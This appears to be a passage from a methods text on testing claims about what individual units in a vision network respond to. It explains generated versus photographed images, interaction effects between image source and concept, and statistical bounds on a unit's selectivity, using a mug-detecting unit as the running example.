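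To show that mugs can activate a unit, a researcher needs generated images of mugs whose activations rank high among those of photographs, and generated images of other things whose activations don't. Someone also has to check that the images meant to show mugs do show them. In a user study, Dünkel and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of the images in their filtered benchmark did not show the intended class. A few such errors hardly change an average over fifty images, but they matter if the researcher reports only the image with the highest activation. If the claim is about photographed mugs, a small set of photographs is usually enough to test it, because the effect should be large.

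A claim that a unit prefers mugs to bowls depends on the difference between its responses to two groups of generated images. The main danger is therefore an interaction, in which using generated images instead of photographs changes the response to one concept more than the other. The right checks are to use several generators and to include a few photographs of each concept. These checks matter most when the unit responds similarly to both concepts, because an interaction of 0.5 can't reverse a preference of 2.0 but can reverse one of 0.3.

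Claims about how strongly a unit responds need more evidence. Comparing generated images with each other doesn't help, because it cancels out the effect of the images being generated, which is part of what the researcher needs to know. The researcher has to measure the unit's responses to photographs of the concept, use a few photographs to correct the average response to generated images, or show that the two kinds of image produce equivalent responses within a stated margin. Even if the responses match perfectly in strength, the researcher still needs the layer-by-layer similarity check to tell whether the network produces them in the same way.

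Generated images can't show that a unit responds to only one thing, as we saw with the mug unit that also responds to door handles. The best evidence that it does comes from a large, unselected collection of photographs. If none of 50,000 random photographs without a mug activates the unit above some threshold, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 in 100,000 such photographs would. That still allows up to 600 in a collection of ten million, and the limit applies only to photographs of the kind sampled. If the search finds an exception, such as a kitchen with a prominent door handle, generated kitchens with and without the handle can help show whether the handle is responsible.
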